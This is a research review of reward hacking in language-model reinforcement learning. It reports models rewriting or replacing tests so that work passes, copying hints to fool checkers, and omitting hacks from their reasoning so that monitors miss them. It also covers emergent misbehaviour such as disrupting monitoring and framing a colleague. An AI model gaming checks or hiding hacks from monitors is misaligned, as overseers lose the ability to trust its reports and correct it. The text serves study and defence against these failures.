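The hard problems were those the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems, compared with 61% to 67% for easy ones. A success gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group pass. The advantage is about 1.8 when the pass rate is 21%, but only 0.7 when it is 64%. An accepted trick on a hard problem therefore has about 2.6 times as much influence on training as one on an easy problem.

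The judge sometimes rejects the trick, which then gets a negative advantage. Averaged over both outcomes, the trick's advantage is proportional to its false-positive rate minus the average pass rate, q. A trick that succeeds 61% of the time does far better than the average response on hard problems, where only 21% of responses pass. On easy problems, where 64% pass, it does slightly worse than average, so training should make it less common.

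In each of four extra runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one trick and used exposure to predict which trick would replace it. They were right three times. In the fourth run, the predicted trick had a false-positive rate of 30%, but the judge accepted 26% of all responses, so the trick had almost no advantage and never became common. A score that subtracts q from the false-positive rate separated exploited tricks from the rest slightly better than exposure did, but it also failed to predict the replacement in that run.

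The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. The evidence also comes from one small model and 14 tricks the researchers already knew about. Seeding the tricks shows that a model's propensity to use them matters, but not how a model would acquire them in ordinary training.

### What happens when correct answers and hacks earn the same reward

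A trick can become more common without gaining on correct answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result about training with a KL penalty. The model that makes the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty produces response y to prompt x with probability

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where π_start is the starting checkpoint's probability, r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. All responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them stay the same. Training then works as a filter, which removes rejected responses but leaves the mixture of accepted ones unchanged.

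Suppose a model's answers to one question are 10% correct, 5% hacked and 85% rejected, and the grader gives a reward of 1 to both correct and hacked answers. With β = 0.5, the factor for accepted answers is e² ≈ 7.39. The table shows the result and the limit as the penalty goes to zero.

| Penalty | Correct | Hacked | Rejected | Hacks among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.0% | 5.0% | 85.0% | 33.3% |
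| β = 0.5 | 37.7% | 18.9% | 43.4% | 33.3% |
| β approaching 0 | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% | 33.3% |

Hacks grow from a twentieth of all outputs to a third, but their share of accepted outputs is a third throughout. Researchers could therefore describe the same run as amplifying the hack more than sixfold or as leaving an inherited hack unchanged, depending on which share they measure.

Averaging over many prompts can also mislead, because the overall share of hacks among accepted answers can rise even when the share for each prompt stays the same. Suppose a model answers questions A and B 100 times each. The grader accepts 50 answers to A, all correct, and 10 answers to B, 5 of them hacked, so hacks make up 8.3% of accepted answers. If training raises both acceptance rates to 100% without changing the share of hacks among accepted answers to either question, the overall share rises to 25%. Li and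 colleagues therefore calculate the share for each prompt and then average the results.

### Why real training departs from the filter

The filter describes the best possible result, but actual training takes a limited number of small steps, often with no KL penalty. Even on a single prompt, these steps can change the odds between equally rewarded answers, because the model samples the more probable answer more often and so reinforces it more. If training could adjust each answer independently, a correct answer that started at 10% would become more than twice as likely as a hack that started at 5%. If the starting probabilities were reversed, the hack would gain the same advantage.

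Prompts also affect each other because they share the model's weights. An update that makes a wrong answer more likely on one prompt can make it more likely on others. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer equally often on every prompt, the grader accepts it on a fraction u of them, and a fraction V of all responses pass. If every prompt has equal influence, those that accept the answer push it up by 1 − V each, and those that reject it push it down by V. The net push is proportional to

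$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

When the overall pass rate V is 0.4, a wrong answer accepted on 90% of prompts gets a push of +0.5, while one accepted on 10% gets −0.3. Li and colleagues call this acceptance rate, u, the *universality* of the leak. It corresponds to the false-positive rate that Lyu and colleagues measured by submitting one string to many problems, and both groups compare it with V. Because V rises as training succeeds, a trick may spread early and become less common later.

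### A model small enough to measure exactly

Li and colleagues tested this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters that multiplies single digits. There are only 64 questions and 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate the probability of every answer at every step. The checker always accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer per question. The researchers varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer, from each question having its own to all 64 having the same one.

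Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained on a set of examples in which 3% were hacks. It then answered correctly 44.1% of the time, and 12.8% of its accepted answers were hacks. After reinforcement learning, with the learning rate chosen by final reward, that share fell to 2.5% when each question had its own accepted wrong answer and rose to 16.0% when all questions shared one. True accuracy was 97.4% with separate wrong answers and 84.0% with a shared one.

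Individual runs varied widely around these averages. With a shared wrong answer, the hacked share in the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, with a median of 11%, slightly below its starting value. The learning rate mattered even more. The table shows the average change in the hacked share, in percentage points, over ten seeds per setting. The "exact gradient" runs calculated the update from all possible answers, while the GRPO runs sampled eight answers per question.

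| Training method | Learning rate | Each question has its own wrong answer | All questions share one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 0.0003 | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| Exact gradient | 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Exact gradient | 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| Exact gradient | 0.01 | +21.0 | +86.9 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.0003 | −10.2 | −3.2 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.001 | −9.8 | +62.3 |
| Sampled GRPO | 0.003 | −7.7 | +86.9 |

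The shared wrong answer always did better than the separate ones, but whether it gained or lost overall depended on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.01, even the separate wrong answers spread. Universality therefore gives a wrong answer a consistent advantage in this model, but it isn't enough to predict whether hacking will rise or fall.

To test whether shared weights caused the difference, the researchers gave each question its own copy of the model, trained separately. Whether the wrong answer was common to all the questions then had almost no effect. When it was, the separate copies reduced the hacked share by 9.0 points and reached 95.9% accuracy.

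What the model learned also depended on the starting checkpoint. In the main experiment, earlier training had made each wrong answer more likely on the questions where it was accepted. In another version, the model started out about equally likely to give a particular wrong answer to any question. Training at the selected learning rate then suppressed that answer unless it was accepted on every question, because each rejection made it less likely.

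A developer who wants to repair a grader should look for errors that the model repeats on many prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted wrong answers. At the selected learning rate, accuracy reached 98.7% after they removed a wrong answer shared across prompts, and 90.9% after they removed wrong answers that differed between prompts. At a learning rate three times higher, the gap was 38 percentage points.

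The formula for the net push is a simplification even for this small model. In 70% of individual cases, a more general version correctly predicted whether other prompts would help a hack gain on the correct answer, but it left out influences of similar size. In a large language model, a shared trick would usually be a way of answering rather than one fixed string, and nobody has yet measured how universal such a trick is in the sense used here.

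### How earlier training plants a loophole

Lyu and colleagues put tricks into the fine-tuning data on purpose, but tricks can also end up there by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two Python files. One file contained several numbers and a target, and the model had to fill in an expression that used every number once and equaled the target. The other file contained the test. The model returned both files, so it could change the target or rewrite the test to accept anything. The training reward depended on the returned test, while a separate check against the original puzzle measured true success.

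Only two of the eight models trained with GRPO alone, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, as developers often do, but o4-mini sometimes passed by rewriting the test when it could not solve a puzzle. Fewer than 200 of the 15,599 remaining examples, about 1.2%, were hacks.

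Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked almost none of the puzzles just after fine-tuning, but their hacking rates rose to between 80% and 90% during reinforcement learning. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. The paper states that all the models learned to exploit the reward, but in its results Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero.

A control run gives the clearest evidence that the hacked examples caused the hacking. Khalifa and colleagues removed them from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model actually solved about 78% of the puzzles. The paper doesn't report how many seeds it used, but the difference is too large to be a small fluctuation between runs.

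Exposure may explain how so few examples could have this effect. Rewriting the test works on every puzzle, so its false-positive rate is close to 100%. If the fine-tuned model hacked at the same 1.2% rate as in its training examples, a step with 256 responses would contain about three rewarded hacks (256 × 0.012 × 1). That is close to the exposure of the tricks that models learned in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, though their threshold may not apply to a different task and model.

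The fine-tuning also seems to have affected which hack the model learned. After being fine-tuned to imitate examples from o4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always rewrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had not seen those examples, changed the target instead. For example, when asked to make 57 from four numbers, it found an expression equal to 175 and changed the target to 175. These are different models, so the o4-mini examples may not explain the whole difference.

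Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three smaller models on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Larger shares usually led to earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% at all three shares, even though the smallest set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than in the original data. The share of hacks may matter more than their number, although the original fine-tuning was also much longer.

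Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the smallest share (5% of the examples), far below the 60% it reached without fine-tuning. The other 95% of the examples may have taught it to solve more puzzles, leaving fewer cases where only a hack earned a reward.

### The same ability but a different tendency

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models can respond differently to the same examples. The nonprofit built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole. When it trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems, the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless they were prompted to look for exploits.

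The researchers then fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 in fewer than 5%.

The two models were similarly able to find new exploits but differed greatly in how likely they were to use them. EleutherAI suggests that this may explain why its Qwen3 models were slow to learn hacking from rewards. The study doesn't test that explanation, because it included no reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning and the earlier runs used different sizes of Qwen3. Its results are compatible with Qwen3-8B's high hacking rate in Countdown-Code, where the model could repeat the exploit from its examples instead of finding a new one.

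### When hacks displace correct answers

Once a model has a tendency to hack, further training may or may not favor the hacks over correct answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when it does for a grader that accepts every correct answer. Let g, h and n be the directions in which changing the weights most increases the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers. If q is now the hacked share of accepted answers, that share grows under exact gradient training when

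$$(h-g)\cdot(g-n) + q\,\lVert h-g\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers over rejected ones also favors hacks over correct answers. The second term is never negative. If the directions stay the same, it increases with the hacked share, because hacks contribute more to each update. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, but a negative enough first term can stop it.

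In a simple simulation, reward increased whether the initial hacked share was 10%, 30% or 50%. Correctness rose along with reward at 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

Moya and colleagues also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct, so the model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct, 30% hacked and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, averaged over five seeds, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct.

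If the fine-tuned model reproduced that mixture on every question, a pure filter would have left about half of the accepted answers correct. The true starting mixture may have contained more hacks, since copying a hint is easier than applying the rules. Even so, correctness fell during training. A filter cannot cause that, because when a grader accepts every correct answer, filtering never lowers the probability of a correct answer to any question.

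### Selection or amplification

A fall in correctness is good evidence that training has done more than select among answers the model already gave. Khalifa and colleagues saw this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B as hacking spread. In Zhang's coding experiments, the share of false positives among rewarded programs barely changed, which is consistent with selection alone. The run in which Helff and colleagues' model began listing train labels is harder to classify. True performance leveled off but did not fall, so the lists may have spread mainly on puzzles for which the model had no good rule.

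Li and colleagues suggest that universality, meaning how many problems a loophole works on, explains why some studies find selection and others amplification. A bug that passes Zhang's tests helps on only one exercise, while rewriting a test works on every Countdown puzzle. This hypothesis is reasonable but does not fully fit Zhang's result, because Li's small model usually suppressed such isolated errors, while Zhang found little change. The studies also differed in learning rate, model and starting propensity, any of which could affect the outcome.

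It is harder to test whether reinforcement learning can produce a trick that the starting checkpoint never used. The two models that hacked Countdown-Code without special fine-tuning may have occasionally changed the target or the test before training. At the rate the 14 tricks occurred naturally in Lyu and colleagues' study, a run with 256 responses per step would need more than 8,000 steps to collect 234 examples of them combined, unless rewards made them more common during training. Researchers could easily conclude from a small experiment that such a trick is absent, while a much larger training run might sample it often enough to reinforce it.

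To tell selection from amplification, researchers need to compare the accepted answers to each prompt before and after training and know which are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions about the task, no method is guaranteed to distinguish hacks from correct answers using only the prompts, responses and rewards. Independently checking some of the answers can provide the missing information. When the team did this for a random quarter of the accepted answers in the digit task and used the results to adjust the updates, the model's final accuracy was 95.2% instead of 2.2%.

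## What the tasks, prompts and tools around the grader change

A hint in the prompt can make a model much more likely to try a loophole, even when the grader stays the same. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained two OLMo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with tests that a program could bypass. When the prompt described the loopholes, all four models learned to hack in most runs. When the models could know about the loopholes only from documents in earlier training, only the OLMo models learned to hack.

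### Hints in the prompt and knowledge from documents

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, set out to reproduce a 2025 result from Anthropic. Anthropic had found that a model that learned to hack its coding tasks also began to misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's model or training environments, so the team rebuilt the experiment with open models and tools.

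The tasks were competitive programming problems, without the easy ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. Three loopholes let a program pass the tests without solving the problem. The researchers gave the models information about these loopholes in two ways:

- **Hints.** The system prompt described the loopholes in detail but told the model not to use them. The team trained each model with three strengths of KL penalty, which makes twelve runs.
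- **Documents.** The team fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts that described the loopholes. After a round of instruction tuning, they applied reinforcement learning without hints or a KL penalty, using two seeds per model.

Because of a configuration error, they also trained models that had both the documents and the hints.

| Source of information | OLMo 3 7B and 32B | GPT-OSS 20B and 120B |
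|---|---|---|
| Hints | Hacked in most runs | Hacked in most runs |
| Documents | Hacked in all four runs | Hacked in none of the four runs |
| Documents and hints | Both models learned to hack | Both models learned to hack |

The accidental runs provide the cleanest test of the hints because they differed from the document runs only in the prompt. Adding the hints was enough to make GPT-OSS learn to hack, which it did not do without them.

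The documents had taught the models about the loopholes. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the fine-tuned models mentioned the specific loopholes in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models almost never used the loopholes when the prompt didn't describe them. This low rate of use may explain why GPT-OSS needed the hints.

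It is less clear why OLMo did not. The OLMo models were trained on the documents before any post-training, while OpenAI had already post-trained the GPT-OSS models, so the difference may come from post-training rather than pretraining. GPT-OSS does hack after other kinds of training. In EleutherAI's experiments, the 20B model readily used exploits after imitating examples that demonstrated them, whereas the documents only described hacks.

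The wording of the hints mattered too. Golechha and colleagues tested OLMo 32B with hints written as computer code, hints in detailed English and subtler hints. The detailed English hints led to hacking most consistently.

### Uneven spread to other misbehavior

To find out whether hacking caused other misbehavior, the team also trained control models in the same environments with the loopholes closed, then gave all the models six tests of misalignment. In the runs with hints, most models that had learned to hack were more likely than the controls to disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. GPT-OSS 120B showed little increase. The controls used the strongest of the three KL penalties, so they match only some of the hacking runs exactly.

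The table shows the percentage of misaligned responses. For the hints, it includes three of the most misaligned runs, all without a KL penalty. For the documents, it includes every run that learned to hack.

| Source of information | Model | Disrupts monitoring | Frames a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints | OLMo 7B | 1 | 18 | 4.0 |
| Hints | OLMo 32B | 7 | 27 | 6.4 |
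| Hints | GPT-OSS 20B | 18 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Documents | OLMo 7B, seed 1 | 4 | 65 | 12.8 |
| Documents | OLMo 7B, seed 2 | 10 | 39 | 10.0 |
| Documents | OLMo 32B, seed 1 | 9 | 25 | 6.3 |
| Documents | OLMo 32B, seed 2 | 15 | 15 | 5.7 |

Most of the highest average comes from one test, framing a colleague. OLMo 7B with seed 1 scored 65% on that test, and its scores on all six tests add up to about 77 points. With only the seed changed, the model scored 39% on the same test. The high average is therefore weak evidence that hacking made the model misaligned in general rather than changing its behavior in one scenario.

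The controls weaken the case further. OLMo 7B became slightly more misaligned even with the loopholes closed, so the increase in its hacking run is less clearly significant than its high score suggests. OLMo 32B's increase was significant, but the documents alone had raised its score and that of GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not seen in its own model. With both documents and hints, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack and became significantly less misaligned.

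Some of the disagreement with Anthropic may come from measurement. Golechha and colleagues found that the original tests often counted gibberish or confusion from smaller models as misalignment, so they used a stricter judge. For most runs, they also tested a hand-picked checkpoint from just after hacking peaked. A later checkpoint could have behaved differently, because hacking did not always last. In one long run, OLMo 32B learned to hack, lost nearly all its reward and then learned to hack again, more robustly.

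### Hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention

The KL penalty affected what the models wrote before hacking. Two runs of OLMo 7B that differed only in this penalty had similar hacking rates, but the model was much more likely to leave the hack out of its reasoning with the penalty at 0.02 than with no penalty. It would work through the problem as if to solve it and then submit a program that bypassed the tests, even though the system prompt included an instruction to make its reasoning match its output. OLMo 32B showed the same pattern.

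One possible reason is that the penalty applies to every token. Reasoning about a hack would be unusual for the starting checkpoint, so a long passage of it could incur a large penalty. Ordinary reasoning followed by a short hack would earn the same test reward while departing less from the checkpoint. Golechha and colleagues don't test this explanation. They also don't claim that the penalty causes the omission, because they compared only two pairs of runs and didn't repeat them on more seeds.

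If the effect is real, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning could miss more hacks in models trained with a strong penalty. The penalty might still be useful, because in a separate set of OLMo 32B runs, models took longer to learn to hack when the penalty was higher.

### A loophole that models find without a hint

The models in the institute's experiments had hints or documents to learn from. An open-source coding benchmark built around Qwen3-4B shows that a small model can also find a loophole by itself. The tasks are medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website for practicing programming. A flaw in the environment lets a submitted program replace the tests with its own. The prompt names the function that runs the tests but doesn't mention the flaw.

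The benchmark's developers trained the model with GRPO for 200 steps, with 256 responses per step and three seeds for each version of the recipe. With the flaw in place, every run had more hacks than correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. On problems not used in training, the trained models hacked 79% of the time, and another 14% of the time they solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests. After the same training with the flaw removed, they hacked about 0% of the time, so reinforcement learning on these problems didn't cause hacking unless the environment rewarded it.

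Before training, the model had hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its responses. With Lyu and colleagues' formula, the exposure at the start was at most

$$256 \times 0.0009 \times 1 \approx 0.23,$$

or about one rewarded hack every four steps. This is far below 1.92, the lowest exposure at which a model learned a trick in their main runs. Their threshold evidently doesn't carry over to this task. The difficulty of the problems may be part of the reason. Correct solutions were rare, and if a hack is the only success among 16 responses to a problem, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9.

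The prompt may also have affected how much the model hacked. In one version, the developers explained that the function raises an error whenever a test fails, and the trained model hacked about 21% of the time instead of 79%. They ran this version only once, and their other experiments varied a lot between seeds, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Penalizing hacks or leaving them out

The benchmark is mainly meant to compare ways to train a model in a flawed environment without teaching it to hack. Two of these methods use a monitor that flags suspected hacks. A *penalty* subtracts as much reward from a flagged response as a correct solution earns. *Screening* removes flagged responses so they don't affect the update.

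With a perfect monitor, the penalty kept hacking at about 0% and screening kept it at 0.9%. In both cases, the models solved more problems than those trained without the loophole. Screening worked slightly less well because it removed only successful hacks. Correct solutions that also tried to replace the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so such attempts kept becoming more common.

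A perfect monitor is rarely available, so the developers also flipped some of its verdicts at random. With a 90% accurate monitor and a penalty, one of the three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. A simple calculation shows why the penalty was too small. A response earned 0.5 points for the correct format and 3 for passing, and the penalty was 3. A hack therefore earned 0.5 points when the monitor caught it and 3.5 when it didn't. On average, it earned

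$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8,$$

which is more than the 0.5 points for an honest but wrong solution. On problems that the model couldn't solve, hacking still paid. With this monitor, the penalty would have to be above 3.33 points to make hacking worse than failing.

Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how well a monitor would work. The developers also tried a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe was only about 80% accurate during training, but with a penalty it prevented hacking in all three runs. With screening, the model still learned to hack in one run. A judge model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was only about 50% accurate but caught roughly 85% to 95% of the hacks. It gave some protection with a penalty, but with screening the model learned to hack in two of the three runs.

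The judge's many false alarms caused a different problem. The penalty punished honest programs and screening removed them from the training data, so the models learned less about coding than they did with the probe or the perfect monitor. Across monitors of the same quality, screening left the models about 2.3 points better at coding than the penalty did, but it was also more likely to fail suddenly. In one run, screening removed more than half of the responses, and the hacks it missed made up most of what was left to learn from.

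### Prompts that permit hacking

Developers can also change the prompt and leave the reward alone. With *inoculation prompting*, they add a request or permission for the unwanted behavior to the training prompt, then remove it after training. They hope the model learns to hack only when asked or allowed to.

Training Qwen3-4B with a prompt that was later removed gave modest and unreliable protection against hacking. Some models rarely hacked once the prompt was gone, while others hacked almost as much as if they had trained without it. The prompt that protected best told the model to focus only on passing the tests and explicitly described the loophole. It also harmed coding performance the most.

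Golechha and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on OLMo 7B, with one run each. The model learned to hack with all of them, soonest when the prompt encouraged it. Anthropic had reported that inoculation prompts reduced the spread from hacking to other misbehavior, but in this experiment the runs with those prompts had the highest rates of disrupting monitoring and framing a colleague. This suggests that developers can't count on the method to work the same way for every model, though there were too few runs to show that the prompts made the spread worse.

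### How training tasks change reasoning habits

Training tasks can also change a model's style when no loophole is involved. In *Vero*, Sarch, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained six copies of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model (one that accepts both images and text), each on 100,000 examples of a different kind of task. They then tested every copy on all six kinds of task and recorded how often various habits appeared in its reasoning.

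| Training tasks | Habit in the reasoning | Frequency in this model | Average across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions and instructions | Imagining a scene | 64% | 57% |
| Charts and documents | Combining information from different regions | 74% | 68% |
| Spatial problems | Describing the image before reasoning about it | 84% | 73% |
| Mathematics and science | Backtracking | 48% | 27% |
| Finding and counting objects | Commenting on its own reasoning or knowledge | 49% | 73% |

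All the models faced the same mix of tests, so these differences come from training. They are six or seven percentage points for captions and charts, and above 20 for mathematics and object search. But the graders changed along with the tasks. A language model judged the captions, while a program compared object locations with the reference answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether the tasks or the graders influenced the habits more.

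Sarch and colleagues also measured the length of each model's reasoning on its own kind of task. The average ranged from 76 words for recognition and general knowledge to 1,983 for spatial problems. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the demands of the task, since identifying a bird's species takes less reasoning than planning a robot's movements.

Training on one kind of task often made the model worse at others. Training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on any one kind of task other than captions and instructions lowered its captions and instructions score by 16 to 36 points. Training it only on captions and instructions lowered every other score by 2 to 8 points. Training it on a mixture of all six kinds of task, with the same total number of examples, raised every score by 0.3 to 4.2 points. The results for Qwen3-VL were broadly similar, but its captions and instructions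 score fell less, by 7 to 14 points.

The required answer format partly caused the damage to captions. Sarch and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on the other five kinds of task and required the model to put its answer inside tags. Its score for captions and instructions fell from 64.8 to 26.8 because it started giving terse answers to every request. When they added guidance to the system prompt and asked for short answers in a box, the score was 47.7. It rose to 70.6 only after they added captions and open-ended instructions to the training tasks, and a judge to grade them.

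Training with the judge led to reward hacking in early runs. Some responses praised themselves as complete and meeting all requirements, which didn't help the user. Others described screenshots with invented pixel measurements and color codes that made them look thorough. Sarch and colleagues instructed the judge to give the lowest score to any response that evaluated itself, and report that these stricter guidelines were enough to stop the reward hacking.

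### Separate domains and mixtures in OLMo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the model family, describes a similar tradeoff in a text-only model. It compares runs that started from a fine-tuned 7B checkpoint and trained on either one domain or a mixture. When the model trained only on instructions that a program can check, such as a limit on length, it improved at following them, but its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, fell. The mixed run reached a similar level of instruction-following and kept its AlpacaEval score high. The developers attribute this to the judge that graded chat responses in the mixture, since it rewarded the model for writing well.

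Training on a mixture also led to lower rewards during training in all three domains the developers compared (chat, instruction-following and mathematics), but scores on separate tests were similar or better. The developers suggest that mixing prevented some reward hacking, which would explain why test scores didn't fall with the rewards, but they didn't count hacks. If both runs used the same number of examples per step, the mixed run had less practice in each domain, which would lower its rewards even if neither model hacked.

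Mixing didn't fully protect chat quality in every OLMo 3 model. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct also trained on a mixture of chat, mathematics and code. During reinforcement learning, its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8, while its score on the 2025 AIME exam rose from 23.3% to 57.9%. The 7B Instruct model lost only 2.4 points on AlpacaEval. A mixture's effect on style therefore seems to depend on the model and the details of the mixture, not just on whether it includes chat.

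### Composer and the tools of a real code editor

The coding models from Cursor, which makes a code editor, show similar side effects in a much larger system. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the company's research team, describes a model built on Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's open model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor continued its pretraining, mostly on code, then trained it with reinforcement learning in a close copy of the editor, with the same tools the finished model would use.

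During this training, the model began writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and using only the terminal, although it had other tools for searching and editing files. Neither habit necessarily makes a program fail its tests, so a grader that checked only whether the code worked might have missed both. When Cursor noticed such behavior in its monitoring, it added rewards to correct it. Other rewards covered coding style and communication, and the model lost reward for some poor uses of tools, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

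Cursor also penalized effort, measured by a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns. The penalty for each extra step shrank as the total grew, which encouraged quick answers to easy requests but left room for long work on hard ones. The model learned to make several tool calls at once. The penalty might also have encouraged the long comments, if it weighted reasoning tokens more heavily than code tokens, but the report doesn't link the two.

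Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports clear cases of reward hacking. Cursor trained this version on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. For some of these tasks, an agent removed a feature from a working software project, and the model had to rebuild it. The project's tests determined the reward. As the model became more capable, it sometimes reconstructed what it needed from traces of the missing code in leftover files.

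The flaw was in the environment, which still contained part of the answer. Even flawless tests could have rewarded the recovered code, because it may have worked correctly. Removing the leftover files would have fixed the problem, much as hiding metadata helped in Thaman's hardened environment.

Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring tools but doesn't say how common they were. It also doesn't report a run on cleaned-up tasks or the same tests on the original Kimi K2.5. The Composer models show that a realistic environment can reward unexpected shortcuts, but without those comparisons we can't tell how much of the behavior came from Kimi K2.5 and how much from Cursor's training.

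## Why some recipes produce longer answers

Training with a grader that checks only the final answer can still make a model's responses longer. Liu and colleagues traced part of this effect to the GRPO objective, which divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. They removed this division and one other term, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with the original and modified objectives. The modified version produced much shorter wrong answers, with about the same accuracy.

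### How dividing by length protects long failures

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and then averages over the tokens. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, response i changes the weights in the direction

$$\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t}),$$

where |o_i| is the number of tokens and each term in the sum is the direction that makes one token more likely. Suppose two wrong answers have an advantage of −1, and one has 500 tokens while the other has 2,000. Each token in the short answer gets a penalty of 1/500, and each token in the long one gets 1/2,000. The long failure is discouraged only a quarter as strongly per token. Among correct answers, the same division favors the short ones.

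A toy model shows how this can change the average length. Suppose the model stops after each token with the same small probability, and training can change only that probability. One group contains two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each, with an advantage of +1, and two wrong answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens, with an advantage of −1. If every token counts equally, the push toward stopping has the same sign as

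$$-\sum_i A_i|o_i| = -(1{,}000 + 1{,}000 - 500 - 2{,}000) = +500.$$

Training therefore shortens the answers, which makes sense because the wrong ones are longer on average. With GRPO's division, the push toward stopping is instead

$$\sum_i \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} = \frac{1}{1{,}000} + \frac{1}{1{,}000} - \frac{1}{500} - \frac{1}{2{,}000} = -0.0005,$$

so training lengthens them. Each response contains only one decision to stop, and the division penalizes that decision four times as heavily in the 500-token failure as in the 2,000-token one.

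*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct responses in a group are longer than the wrong ones, so it merely amplifies a pattern the model already has. In the toy model, this is true when every token counts equally, but not when GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, as it originally did. That division lengthens the answers even though the correct ones are shorter on average.

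### Two ways to correct the objective

Liu and colleagues call their corrected version Dr. GRPO. If m(A) stands for GRPO's clipped term for one token with advantage A, the new objective is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} m_{i,t}(\tilde A_i), \qquad \tilde A_i = r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G).$$

In the code, a constant such as the maximum response length replaces |o_i|. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), these changes reduce bias but make the gradients noisier.

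DAPO keeps the usual advantage but divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}|o_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} m_{i,t}(A_i).$$

In the toy example, every token gets a weight of 1/4,500, so the long failure has four times as much total influence as the short one. If all four answers were twice as long, DAPO would halve the weight of each token, while Dr. GRPO would leave it unchanged.

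### What happened to correct and wrong answers

Qwen2.5-1.5B's responses grew longer as its reward rose, both with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing with GRPO, but Dr. GRPO limited their growth. Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference on a Llama 3.2 model with extra mathematical pretraining. With GRPO, that model's reward and response length rose together, which a researcher could mistake for the emergence of long reasoning.

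The division by length may not explain the whole difference in these experiments, because Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes how much each question counts. When one of 16 responses succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 when half succeed. Dividing by it roughly doubles the relative weight of the harder question, and giving hard questions more weight may also lengthen answers.

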